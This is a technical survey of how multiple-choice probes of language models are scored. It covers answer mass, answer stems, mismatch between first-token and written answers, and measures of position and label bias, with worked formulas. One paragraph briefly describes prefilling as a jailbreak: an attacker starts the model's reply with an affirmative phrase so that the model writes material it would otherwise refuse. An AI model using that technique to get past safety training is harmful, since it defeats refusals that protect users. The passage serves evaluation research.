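Early research on answer mass came from scoring the text of each option. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) described a question about what a man should use to submerge himself in water. The only sensible option is "whirlpool bath", but a language model gives a much higher probability to "bathtub", which isn't an option. That leaves less probability for "whirlpool bath", so a worse option such as "puddle" can score higher. They called this surface form competition because different wordings of one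 idea compete for a fixed amount of probability.

To correct for this, they divided each option's probability after the question by its probability after a short generic lead-in, such as "the answer is:". This favours options that the question makes more likely over options that are common phrases anyway. For the largest GPT-3 model, it raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%.

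If competition from other wordings is what lowers accuracy, then moving more probability onto the listed options should raise it. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, tested this. They began by working out when the missing mass could matter at all. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of the two most probable options. Even if all the probability outside the options belonged to the runner-up, the winner would stay the same as long as

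1 − μ(c) < p₁ − p₂

If a model puts 0.55 on "whirlpool bath" and 0.35 on "puddle", the remaining 0.10 is outside the answer options. Even if all of it went to "puddle", "whirlpool bath" would still win by 0.55 to 0.45. The missing probability can't change the winner when it is smaller than the gap between the top two options. That gap can't be larger than the total answer mass, so this condition can hold only when the answer mass is above one half. Below that, the missing probability could always have changed the result.

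The condition rules out only errors caused by missing mass. In the earlier invented question about Lisbon and Oslo, the answer mass was 0.93, and the gap between the options was 0.31 in one order and 0.23 in the other. Both gaps are well above the missing 0.07, so the missing mass could not have changed either choice, but the two choices still contradict each other.

### More mass without more accuracy

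Wiegreffe and colleagues gave six models questions from three benchmarks in three formats: the question alone, the question with its options in a sentence, and the question with lettered options. With one worked example in the prompt, the lettered format brought the answer mass close to 100% for every model but improved accuracy for only some. FLAN-T5 and OpenAI's text-davinci-003, the strongest of the six, did well only when the prompt included the options. GPT-3 davinci and an instruction-tuned version of it were about equally accurate in all formats. OPT 30B and GPT-3 curie were most accurate in the format with the lowest mass. On MMLU, the rank correlation between mass and accuracy ranged from −0.84 for these two models to 1.00 for FLAN-T5.

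Some of the drop for the weaker models may have come from the lettered format, which also requires a model to connect each letter with its option. In another test, which avoids this problem, they showed models the options of MMLU questions without the questions. On average, the answer mass rose from 0% to 67%, while accuracy stayed between 24% and 30%, close to guessing. Adding the question then raised the mass by only 3 percentage points but accuracy by 12. Most of the answer mass came from seeing the options, so a high value shows that the model has picked up the format but is little evidence that it has understood the question.

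The remedy that Holtzman and colleagues proposed is also much less useful now. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that it always helped when the prompt left out the options, but usually lowered the accuracy of the strongest models, which did best when the prompt included them.

These models are several years old, but the Qwen3 forecasts also show that two versions of a probe can have nearly perfect mass and still differ in how well they measure their target. Either deleting the quoted letter instruction or adding the answer stem brought the median mass above 0.999. The forecasts' average AUC was 0.565 after the deletion and 0.616 with the stem. With Llama-3-8B included in the average, the stem's advantage was 0.049, with an interval from 0.019 to 0.079.

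A model can also write a valid label that answers a different question. One grading prompt in the OpenCompass package quotes a question with its own options A to D, shows a candidate answer, and requires the judge to write A for "correct" or B for "incorrect". Guo and colleagues ran it 1,000 times with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the judge. Every reply contained a valid verdict, so a check on the share of valid answers would have found no problem, but 23 verdicts were wrong. They then reordered the quoted options on 500 pairs of question and candidate answer. The judge made 44 errors when the right answer to the quoted question had the same letter as the wrong verdict, and 1 when the right answer was C or D. In most of the errors, the judge had apparently answered the quoted question, and the software recorded that letter as a grade.

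### Whether the first token matches the written answer

A more direct test is to let the model finish its reply and see whether it chooses the same option. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, ran this test on six chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. They asked each of 414 survey questions about public issues ten times, with the options shuffled. A classifier they had trained on hand-labelled replies extracted the choice from the text with 99% accuracy.

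The two methods often disagreed. The mismatch rate fell with model size in the Llama 2 family, from 66.2% for the 7B model to 13.3% for the 70B model. Refusals caused part of the mismatch, but a considerable share had other causes. The 7B model declined to answer about half of the questions in its written replies. Telling the models to start with a single letter lowered the mismatch for five of the six models but did not remove it.

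Adding an example of the format made things worse for most models. The example ended in "Answer: C", and it changed Llama 2 70B's label probabilities far more than its written answers. C became the model's most probable label about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread much more evenly over the options.

On MMLU, Wang and colleagues found a 51.4% mismatch between first-token and written answers for Llama 2 7B, but its accuracy was only about six points lower from the first token (34.9%) than from the text (41.0%). The gap was much larger for Gemma-7B. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports a mismatch of 56.8% for that model, with accuracies of 30.2% from the first token and 50.8% from the text. For Mistral-7B, which had a mismatch of only 10.2%, the two accuracies were almost equal. In the models with high mismatch, the written answers were also more stable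 than the first-token answers when the researchers added typos or swapped words in the question.

Some of this came from scoring the wrong position. Llama 2 begins its replies with a space token, and Gemma usually repeats the word "Answer:" first. The second study also scored the second token for Llama 2 and the third for Gemma. This made the choices slightly more stable, but still less stable than the written answers.

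A mismatch rate combines two problems that answer mass can partly separate. If a model opens with "Sure", the mass on the labels is low and the check detects the problem. If it opens with "A possible answer could be C", the mass on A may be high and the check misses the problem. More recent results suggest that the first-token choice and the written answer can agree under good conditions. In Guo and colleagues' reading task, three Qwen3 models named a letter in 719 of 720 written replies, and the first-token choice matched that letter in all 719. The task used factual questions and asked for exactly one letter, and the researchers scored the form of the letter that these models normally write. These results don't overturn the 2024 results on opinion questions, which are a harder test because many models refuse or qualify their answers.

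### Answer stems as a repair

An answer stem addresses low answer mass by supplying the opening words the model would otherwise write. Cappelletti and colleagues, who call this prefilling, tested it on eight open models and fourteen benchmarks. Their usual stem was "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". Average accuracy gains ranged from 1.8 percentage points for Ministral-8B to 25.9 for Gemma-2-9B. On MMLU, the share of questions on which Llama-3.1-8B's top token was a valid label rose from 9.5% to 99.3%, and the model's accuracy rose from 63.1% to 68.4%.

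Asking for a bare label in the prompt was less reliable. For Mistral-Nemo-12B on MMLU, that request lowered accuracy from 65.1% to 58.1%, while the stem raised it to 66.0%. Guo and colleagues also put markers around the quoted question and asked Qwen3-4B not to answer it, but the answer mass was still below one half on 43 of 64 items, compared with 2 for the stem. Rewriting the whole prompt worked better. When they had a language model write two new versions from a description of the task, an answer letter was no longer the most common opening with either version for any of the eight models tested. Three models still had a median mass below one half with each version, mostly because of faults in how their labels or prompt endings were tokenised.

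Stems also make it less likely that a letter is the first word of a sentence. Cappelletti and colleagues counted how many different tokens followed a valid label. For Phi-4-14B on MMLU, their figures imply about 84 different second tokens without the stem and about 4 with it. A full stop or the end of the reply usually follows a letter given as an answer, whereas almost any noun or adjective can follow the article "A".

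The exact wording of the stem seems to matter little. Ten versions gave similar accuracies in most cases, and in the forecasting task the single word "Number:" did as well as the longer stem. Adding a stem improved results overall, but on Social IQa, a test of reasoning about social situations, it lowered the share of valid top tokens for Ministral-8B from 94.3% to 71.5%. On Moral Stories, it lowered the accuracy of Gemma-7B from 77.5% to 64.3%. Adding a stem changes the probe, so researchers who do so need to measure its answer mass again.

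A stem also prevents the model from reasoning before it answers. Accuracy with the stem was generally about the same as with freely written replies, which a larger Llama model classified, but it was noticeably lower on MathQA and the harder part of the ARC science questions.

### Answers the model would not have given

The main objection to stems is that they can make a model answer when it would otherwise have declined. Prefilling began as an attack on safety training. The attacker starts the model's reply with words such as "Sure! Here's the answer:", and the model continues with material it would normally refuse to write. A stem on a multiple-choice probe works the same way. With a stem, a model that refuses half of a set of opinion questions could appear to have a clear opinion on all of them.

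In the forecasting experiment, Guo and colleagues let Llama-3-8B write freely, and on 124 of 240 passages it discussed the question in prose without ever giving one of the permitted numbers. With the stem, they got a forecast for every passage. The Qwen3 models did write numbers, but nearly always the same one, and Qwen3-14B wrote "70" on 232 of 240 passages. Averaged over the four models, the written forecasts had an AUC of 0.536 and the stemmed ones 0.613. The stemmed forecasts therefore contained information that the models' ordinary replies didn't, so they were a poor guide to what those models would tell a user.

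How much this matters depends on what the probe is for. If it tests what a model knows, an answer key can confirm that the stemmed answers contain real knowledge, and it hardly matters that the model would have phrased its reply differently. If it measures a model's opinions or values, a refusal is part of the result. The stemmed score then describes which option the model would pick once it had begun to name one, which is a narrower claim than that the model holds that view. Sampling some replies without the stem and counting the refusals shows how often the model declines to answer when it isn't given the stem.

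## How is order bias measured?

A model with high answer mass can still have order bias. The smallest test for order bias is to present the same two options in both orders. A single order is not enough, because a model that picks the first option 70% of the time may favor the first position, or the better option may come first more often. Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, ran into this problem with JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability for each answer on a fixed list instead of writing text. They had JEV compare survey answers in both orders, but could not compare its position bias with that of previously published models, which were given each pair in only one order.

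### Content and position from one swapped pair

Suppose a model chooses option X over option Y with probability 0.90 when X comes first and 0.40 when X comes second. If p₁ and p₂ stand for these two renormalised probabilities, then

mean preference for X = (p₁ + p₂) / 2 = 0.65

position effect = (p₁ − p₂) / 2 = 0.25

Averaging X's results over the two orders cancels the effect of order, because X comes first once and second once. Subtracting one result from the other removes the preference for X, which is present in both orders, and leaves how far coming first raises X above its mean and how far coming second lowers it. This is usually called the position effect, although it also includes any label effect if A always labels the first option.

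The position effect also equals the first-choice rate (how often the model chooses the first option) minus the one half expected without an order effect. Here the first option has a probability of 0.90 in one order (X) and 0.60 in the other (Y), so the average is 0.75 and the position effect is 0.25. In the earlier invented question about Lisbon and Oslo, the same arithmetic gives a mean preference for Lisbon of 52%, so the model hardly prefers either city, and a position effect of 0.145.

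The model's choice changes from X to Y after the swap because the position effect, 0.25, is larger than the 0.15 between the mean preference, 0.65, and indifference. Ties aside, the more probable option changes exactly when the position effect is larger than the distance between the mean preference and one half.

### The same pair in log-odds

The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). For two labels it equals the gap between their log-probabilities, so it can be computed without renormalising. A probability of 0.90 has log-odds of 2.20, and 0.40 has log-odds of −0.41. If the content preference c and the position effect b add up on this scale, then

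c + b = 2.20 and c − b = −0.41

which gives c = 0.90 and b = 1.30. Order outweighs content here too.

For a single swapped pair, the two forms always give the same result for which option the model prefers and whether its choice changes with the order, but they can differ on how strong the preference is. Converting c = 0.90 back to a probability gives 71%, compared with the mean of 65%, because averaging probabilities pulls the result toward 50% whenever there is a position effect. *DIAL* (2026), which fits an order effect for each of several language-model judges, makes the same distinction between a debiased preference and an order-averaged one. *OSCAR* (2026) points out that leaving position out of such a fit can make a judge look less sensitive to quality than it is.

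The two forms can rank items differently. If one item has c = 2 and b = 4, the model chooses X with probability 0.998 in one order and 0.119 in the other, for a mean of 0.56. Another item with c = 0.5 and no position effect has a mean of 0.62. The first item has the stronger preference in log-odds but the weaker one in probabilities.

The size of the position effect depends on whether it is measured in log-odds or probability. A log-odds effect of 1.30 moves the probability by 0.29 either way if the options are otherwise equally likely, but only by 0.03 if the content preference is 4 in log-odds. Huang calls this saturation. A model can seem free of order bias because the questions were easy for it. In one set of 27,367 pairs, Denney and DiGiuseppe found that option order changed none of the 12,103 choices to which JEV gave a probability above 0.95. By their figures, about 84% of the changes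 came from the fifth of pairs where JEV gave its choice the lowest probability.

Log-odds are therefore better for comparing how susceptible models are to order, while probabilities better show how much order changed the answers to these particular questions. But log-odds exaggerate differences near certainty (0.999 and 0.9999 are 2.3 apart), and they are infinite when an interface rounds a probability to 0 or 1. One swapped pair also gives only two numbers for two unknowns, so it can't show whether order adds a constant to the log-odds.

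### Flip rate and first-choice rate

The most common measure of order bias over a set of questions is the flip rate, the share of questions on which the model chooses a different option (not a different letter) after the options swap places. If the researcher takes the more probable label as the model's choice, the flip rate is also the share of questions on which the position effect outweighs the content preference.

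A flip can go in either direction. If F is the share of items on which the model picks the first option both times, and B the share on which it picks the second option both times, then

flip rate = F + B

first-choice rate = 1/2 + (F − B) / 2

With F and B both at 30%, the first-choice rate is exactly one half, as it would be for an unbiased model, yet order decides 60% of the items. Denney and DiGiuseppe found a milder case, in which JEV leaned toward the second option by an average of 0.0358 on answers about interest rates but only 0.0030 on answers about the US debt ceiling. The flip rates were almost the same, at 8.8% and 8.5%, so order still mattered for the debt-ceiling answers despite the near-zero average.

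Counting F and B separately shows whether the flips mostly go in the same direction. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second-listed summary in both orders for 794 pairs and the first-listed summary in both orders for only one. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the corresponding counts were 68 and 38, so more than half of the flips cancel out in a signed average.

The flip rate misses position effects that are too small to change the choice. The mean absolute effect, the average of |p₁ − p₂| / 2 over items, includes them and doesn't let effects in opposite directions cancel. For example, two items with effects of +0.25 and −0.25 have a signed mean of 0 but a mean absolute effect of 0.25. The mean absolute effect works best with probabilities read directly from the model, because when p₁ and p₂ are estimated from a few sampled replies, chance differences between them raise it above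 zero even without any order bias.

A design that uses fewer queries shows each item once, in a random order. This gives a fair estimate of the first-choice rate, but it can't measure the flip rate or mean absolute effect because no item appears in both orders. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) reports some success at predicting flips from a judge's internal activations in one order, but the researchers still needed both orders to find out which pairs had flipped.

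### Flips caused by sampling

If the model samples its replies, it can choose differently the second time by chance. For one independent reply in each order, with m for the mean preference and d for the position effect, the probability of a flip is

p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁) = 2m(1 − m) + 2d²

In the worked example, this is 0.455 + 0.125 = 0.58. A model that chose X with probability 0.65 in both orders would have no order bias, but its sampled choices would still flip 45.5% of the time.

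The chance term, 2m(1 − m), can't exceed one half, so a flip rate clearly above 50% indicates an order effect. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, applied this ceiling to four families of open models that compared pairs of responses. The Gemma judge reversed 78.8% of its verdicts and Yi 53.4%, both too many for chance alone. If the responses' content had no influence, Gemma's rate would correspond to choosing the first response about 88% of the time.

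Llama (47.3%) and Qwen (42.1%) were below the ceiling, but this doesn't rule out order bias, since their reversals could come from chance or from a milder order effect. Sampling several replies in each order or reading the answer probabilities would help distinguish the two.

### Separating position from label

Swapping Lisbon and Oslo did not show whether the bias came from the first position or the letter A. To separate them, the researcher varies position and label independently, so that each option appears in each position with each label. With two options, this takes four prompts per item. The table adds two invented readings to the worked example.

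| Prompt | Place of X | Label of X | Probability of X | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: X, then B: Y | first | A | 0.90 | 2.2 |
| A: Y, then B: X | second | B | 0.40 | −0.4 |
| B: X, then A: Y | first | B | 0.55 | 0.2 |
| B: Y, then A: X | second | A | 0.83 | 1.6 |

The average log-odds of X are 1.2 when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second. Half the difference, 0.3, is the position effect. The average is 1.9 when X has the label A and −0.1 when it has the label B, so the label effect, calculated the same way, is 1.0. The plain swap uses only the top two rows and gives the sum of the two effects, 1.3. Most of this apparent preference for the first position is a preference for the label A.

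The two effects can also oppose each other. A position effect of −1.0 and a label effect of +1.0 would cancel out in a plain swap, so the probe would give balanced answers only as long as the labels stayed the same.

Four readings also let us check that the average preference for X is the same whether the labels run A, B or B, A. In the table, it is 0.9 both ways. If the averages differ, the unusual labelling has changed the model's preference. Huang crosses position and label in this way for moral dilemmas and adds the polarity of the question as a third factor.

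Replacing the alphabet is easier than using the crossed design, but shows less. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions from Ukrainian judicial exams, with the options labelled in Latin letters, Cyrillic letters or digits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first of four options 9.2%, 9.8% and 9.0% of the time, so its avoidance of the first option did not depend on which symbols were used. Its rate for the last option varied more, between 31.0% and 47.7%. In all three sets, the first symbol labelled the first option, so an aversion to whichever symbol begins a series would produce the same result as an aversion to the first position. Only the crossed design could distinguish the two.

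### More than two options

Four options have 24 possible orders. Researchers often use only the four rotations (ABCD, DABC and so on), which put every option in every position once. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) defines the flip rate for this design as the share of items on which the chosen option changes in any of the rotations. This rate cannot exceed the rate over all 24 orders. If the labels stay fixed, each position always has the same label, so the rotations cannot separate the effects of position and label. Rotating the labels separately from the options solves this but requires 16 prompts per item.

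If the questions have an answer key, the researcher can put the right answer in each slot in turn and compare the accuracies, as *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) does. The gap between the best and worst slots shows how much placement alone could change a score. Ok and colleagues show that the accuracies in any two rotations can differ by at most the flip rate, because a stable item is either right in all rotations or wrong in all.

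They also derive an upper limit on the flip rate, which matters when comparing models. A model that changes its answer to an item must get that item wrong at least once, so with K options and an average accuracy of A, the flip rate can't exceed K(1 − A). A model with 95% accuracy on four-option questions can flip on at most 20% of them. Its low flip rate may therefore reflect its accuracy more than its resistance to reordering.

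Without a key, a researcher can count how often the model picks each slot and take the standard deviation of those shares. An item with a stable choice lands once in every slot over the rotations, so it can't make the shares uneven. Only flipping items can. This gives the exact identity

standard deviation of slot shares = flip rate × positional skew

where the positional skew is the standard deviation of the slot shares among flipping items alone. A model that flips on 40% of items with a skew of 0.05 gets the same score, 0.02, as one that flips on 10% with a skew of 0.20. Ok and colleagues found nearly such a match between Qwen2.5-72B on a test of physical common sense and Llama-3.2-3B on a test of logic, so they recommend reporting the two factors separately.

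Another common summary is a chi-square test of whether the slots receive equal numbers of choices. If n_j is the number of choices in slot j, N the total and K the number of slots,

χ² = the sum over slots of (n_j − N/K)² / (N/K)

Suppose a model answers 400 questions, each asked once with its options in random order, and picks the four slots 130, 100, 90 and 80 times. Then χ² is 14.0, well above the 5% significance threshold of 7.8 for four slots. With ten times as many questions and the same shares, χ² would be 140, so the value depends on the sample size as well as the bias. The standard test also assumes that answers are independent, but answers to rotations of the same item are not.

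Like the first-choice rate, chi-square misses biases that cancel across items. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), a study of judges that score responses with a rubric, GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest bias by chi-square. Its top-ranked response still changed between orders on 21% to 38% of prompts.

### Slot accuracies that sum to one

A model with a strong position effect may still be using the content of the options. Ovcharov devised a test for this while checking whether models could answer the judicial exam questions from the options alone. Using a single fixed order made the scores hard to interpret. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2%, above the 25% expected from guessing, but it chose A on 92% of items, and A was the right answer to 29%. Its position preference alone would produce a score of 28.7%, calculated by multiplying its share of choices in each slot by the share of right answers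 there and adding the products.

The test puts the right answer in each of the four slots in turn and keeps the other options in their original relative order. If the model's choice doesn't depend on content, its accuracy with the answer in slot j equals the rate at which it picks slot j. Those rates add up to one, so the four accuracies do too, even if the model strongly favors one slot. Ovcharov ran this test on 400 items, again with the questions hidden.

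| Model | Gap between best and worst slots | Sum of slot accuracies | Mean accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 0.180 | 1.085 | 0.271 (0.239 to 0.304) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.528 | 1.427 | 0.357 (0.325 to 0.389) |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.085 | 2.009 | 0.502 (0.461 to 0.542) |

Sonnet was right on 12.2% of items when the correct answer came first and 65.0% when it came last. Its accuracies across all answer positions still add up to well over one, so it was also recognising correct answers. Nova Pro's mean accuracy can't be distinguished from 25%.

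The same logic works for probes without an answer key. A researcher can move any option, such as the cautious one, through the slots and add up the rates at which the model picks it. With two options, this sum is p₁ + p₂, twice the mean preference. It is 1.30 in the worked example and 1 for a model that always answers A.

If the probabilities of choosing the cautious option in the two orders add up to a sum clearly different from one, the content of the options affects the model's choice. A sum of one doesn't rule this out. For example, a model that always takes the cautious option on half the items and always the reckless option on the other half has an average sum of one, although it never chooses by position. The sums for individual items would be 2 or 0, which shows that content determined the choices.

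### Prompts without content

Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), in *SCOPE*, estimate a model's position habits without using real questions. They send it thousands of null prompts, which ask it to choose between meaningless strings of letters, and record how often it picks each slot. They then place the right answers of a real benchmark mostly in the slots that the model rarely picks, with probabilities proportional to 1/p_j, where p_j is the model's rate for slot j. With n slots, a model that chose purely by position would be right with probability

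n / (the sum over slots of 1/p_j)

which is never more than 1/n. For rates of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, it is 0.19, compared with 0.40 if every answer were in the favourite slot. Placement can matter a great deal. When Jeong and colleagues put the right answers to MMLU questions only in slots that Claude 3 Haiku tended to avoid, its accuracy fell from 67.0% to 53.3%.

The method's weakness is its assumption that a model has the same order bias on real questions as on meaningless ones. JEV's average lean differed between two sets of real questions, which suggests that the assumption can fail. A null prompt also gives the model no reason to prefer one option over another, so position can have its largest effect there. The null-prompt rates are therefore weak evidence of how many real items have answers that depend on order.

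Jeong and colleagues also remove the labels, or replace them all with the same dash, so that the model cannot favour a particular letter. In a preliminary test on Claude 3 Haiku, accuracy was 67.6% with the original labels and order, 67.1% without labels, 64.6% with shuffled options, and 23.8% with both changes. They attribute the collapse to the loss of shortcuts. This explanation is doubtful because each change alone lowered accuracy by at most three points, and a fault in matching unlabelled answers to shuffled options would produce the same collapse. The model also spread its choices most evenly across the slots when both changes were made, so an even spread does not prove that a probe works.

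### How many items are enough?

Intervals for any of these measures usually come from a bootstrap over items. The researcher draws items at random with replacement to make a new set the size of the original, recomputes the measure, and repeats this a few thousand times, then takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. All the prompts made from one item have to stay together, because their answers are related. In Ovcharov's slot test, treating the 1,600 answers as independent would give GPT-5.6 a margin of about ±0.025, but the item-level margin is ±0.041. For the same reason, Huang's intervals come from resampling at most eighteen dilemmas, even though the study used 1.35 million model calls.

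For planning, a simple formula is close enough. If s is the standard deviation of the measure across items and h the desired margin either way, a 95% interval needs about

n = (1.96 × s / h)²

items. For a flip rate f, s is √(f(1 − f)). For a mean position effect, s has to come from a pilot run, and the table assumes 0.2.

| Margin | Flip rate near 50% | Flip rate near 10% | Mean position effect |
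|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.05 | 385 | 139 | 62 |
| ±0.03 | 1,068 | 385 | 171 |
| ±0.02 | 2,401 | 865 | 385 |

These numbers refer to different questions, each asked in both orders. Asking the same questions again doesn't reduce the number needed. A probe with 50 questions and a flip rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, which is precise enough to detect a severe order bias but not to rank two similar models.

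## How large is order bias in current models, and what drives it?

On English factual questions, moving the right answer to a different position usually changes accuracy by less than ten percentage points in all but the smallest models. The effect can be several times larger in small models, in other languages, and on questions where no option is clearly best.

### Accuracy with the right answer in each slot

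*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* reports the widest recent test on benchmark questions, covering eight models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI. The researchers put the right answer to every MMLU question in slot A, then B, then C, then D, and recorded the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy across the four positions. They used four prompts: the question alone, the question after five worked examples, the question with "Let's think step by step", and the question after five examples that include reasoning. The models wrote out their answers at temperature 0 with thinking mode off. The table gives the gaps in percentage points.

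| Model | Question alone | Five examples | Step by step | Five examples with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

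Given five worked examples, Qwen3-1.7B had the largest gap, 56.9 points, when the right answer moved from A to B. The examples also made DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-30B much more sensitive to order. This may be because the examples' own answers were unevenly spread across the letters and the models picked up the pattern. Similarly, in the survey experiment described earlier, a single example ending in "Answer: C" made Llama 2 70B more likely to choose C.

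The paper's figures mainly show that the smallest model is much more biased than the rest, which only partly supports its conclusion that larger models are much less biased. Averaged over the four prompts, the gap is 20.7 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 5.4 for Qwen3-8B, 3.8 for Qwen3-32B and 6.6 for Qwen3-235B. Qwen3-32B has the smallest average of any model, slightly below GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4.

Reasoning before the answer has a clearer effect. The prompt "Let's think step by step" reduced the gap for six of the eight models, and the average gap fell from 8.0 to 3.5 points. But GPT-5.2's gap stayed at 3.6 points with this prompt and rose to 8.1 with the reasoned examples.

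Like the rotation results described earlier, these gaps are lower limits on the flip rate. Changes in opposite directions cancel out, so order may have affected many more answers.

### Other languages and thinking mode

The same researchers ran the step-by-step prompt on 1,425 questions in each of four other languages, and most gaps were larger than in English. Qwen3-32B's gap was 2.9 points in English and 29.5 in Arabic, and Qwen3-30B's was 3.4 in English and 27.5 in Japanese. GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese but no more than 6.0 in the other three languages, and the researchers don't explain why. DeepSeek-V4's gap never exceeded 3.4 points. No language was consistently the worst, so a small gap in one language is weak evidence that the same model will have a small gap in another.

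The paper also describes models with thinking mode on, which write out long reasoning before they answer, as nearly immune to position bias. The multiple-choice evidence for this comes from two DeepSeek models. V3.2 was less biased with thinking on, while V4 already chose almost evenly among the answer positions without it and answered less accurately with it. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, however, raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's gpt-oss models did not steadily reduce the bias from the order of the score options.

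### Questions without a clear right answer

Judging which of two replies is more persuasive is closer to a preference question. In *PERSO*, Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues (2026) showed models 200 posts from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, each with two replies, only one of which had changed the poster's mind. The model rated both replies from 1 to 4, with no ties allowed, and the higher rating counted as its choice. They tested twelve models and also ran three of them with thinking, which made 15 configurations. Twelve of the configurations chose the first reply between 45% and 58% of the time. The other three, Gemma-27B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, chose the second reply 60% to 65.5% of the time.

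With 200 items, the margin of error is about plus or minus seven points, so most of the twelve can't be distinguished from an even split. Each pair also appeared in only one order, so there is no way to tell from this study how many choices would have flipped if the order were reversed. Gemma-4B was fairly even on this task, but on four-option questions about the poster's beliefs, emotions and intentions, it chose A between 40% and 52.5% of the time, even though the right answers were in random positions.

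Other judging tasks show larger effects. In *MEDit-Bench* (2026), models compared videos edited by people with videos edited by AI. The human-edited video won 55.6% of the time when it came first and 20.2% when it came second. Repeating the comparison in the same order wouldn't have exposed this bias, because repeated runs agreed closely.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of twelve judge models, found that judges kept the same verdict in only 64.8% of comparisons when the two responses were swapped. They chose the first response in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons and the second in both orders in 4.2%. The bias toward the first response was strongest when they judged relevance and weakest when they judged naturalness.

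In *When the Judge Acts*, Seo (2026) had small vision-language models choose the best of three or four pictures for a written request, with each of 300 sets shown in three rotated orders. Qwen3-VL-4B picked the first picture in 48.8% of its choices, compared with 27.8% expected from an even spread, and its choice changed with the order on 59.7% of the sets. The 8B model from the same family picked the first picture 27.3% of the time, close to the even rate, but its choice still changed on 43.0% of the sets, so measuring the first-choice rate alone would have missed its sensitivity to order.

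The bias can also be mild when there is no right answer. *CCD-Bench* (2025) had 17 models choose among ten responses to cultural dilemmas, each reflecting the values of one part of the world. When models chose the response for Confucian Asia, it was in the first position 15.6% of the time, against 10% expected. The paper calls the overall position bias negligible, but it pooled the totals over all 17 models, so opposite biases in different models would cancel out.

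People also show position bias, so they are an imperfect standard for judging models. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), people and models chose from randomly ordered lists of titles, and people showed more position bias than most of the models.

### Does order decide only the close calls?

*Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2024) was an early attempt to explain order bias. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, the paper found that reordering the options reduced performance by 13% to 75%. Those figures come from an earlier generation of models and are mainly of historical interest, but the paper's explanation is still influential. As Ok and colleagues summarise it, when a model is uncertain between its leading options, its bias toward certain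 positions determines which one it chooses.

Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino (2025), in *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, tested this idea by making the same kind of question progressively harder to decide. They started with 7,609 Italian questions, each with a right answer, a plausible wrong answer and a passage containing the right one. They removed the passage in the second version and replaced both options with irrelevant answers in the third, so there was no good reason to choose either. They also ran the models on pairs of Reddit arguments without the original post. The table shows how many percentage points more often a model chose the better option when it came first than when it came second. In the third version, one irrelevant answer stands in for the better option.

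| Model | With passage | Without passage | Irrelevant answers | Reddit arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +9.4 | +37.4 | +54.0 | −34.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +1.1 | +3.3 | −17.9 | −52.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 | +2.1 | +15.3 | +35.4 | −48.7 |
| Gemini 2 | +1.7 | −6.9 | −26.6 | −29.6 |
| Phi-4-14B | +1.1 | −12.4 | +41.7 | −64.2 |

For all five models, the effect grew each time the question became harder to decide. The direction varied, and Phi-4 went from favouring the second option to favouring the first. On the Reddit arguments, all five favoured the second option. Labruna and colleagues suggest that models may have learned from online debates that the stronger argument often comes later, but they didn't test this. *PERSO* used the same forum, but its results were much more even. Its prompt included the original post and asked for ratings, and most of its models were newer, so any of these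 differences could explain the more even results.

Without the passage, Llama gave 507 invalid replies when the right answer came first and 2,026 when it came second. This difference could account for up to 20 points of its 37.4-point gap. Order can therefore affect whether a model gives a valid answer, as well as which answer it gives.

Ok and colleagues tested the explanation on individual questions, using 41 versions of open models and 12 benchmarks. A small gap between the two most probable options in one order predicted well whether the model's answer would flip in the others, with a median AUC of 0.85. This held even among questions that the model got wrong in every order, so low accuracy doesn't fully explain the flips. Across model-benchmark pairs, the flip rate also fell as accuracy rose (rank correlation −0.95).

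Seo's results are only indirect evidence on the near-tie explanation, because Seo measured closeness by human ratings, while Ok and colleagues used the model's own probabilities. Qwen3-VL-4B's choice changed on 62.8% of the sets in which people had rated the pictures closest in quality, and on 53.6% of those in which the ratings were furthest apart. The margins of error overlap, so closeness in human ratings made little difference, if any. These figures seem to count against the near-tie explanation, but a small model may be unsure between two pictures that people find easy to tell apart.

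A tie does not always produce order bias either. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), judges who could answer "tie" did so every time they compared two identical texts. The same judges showed order effects when one of the texts had what looked like citations. Most multiple-choice probes force a choice, which removes the option to call a tie.

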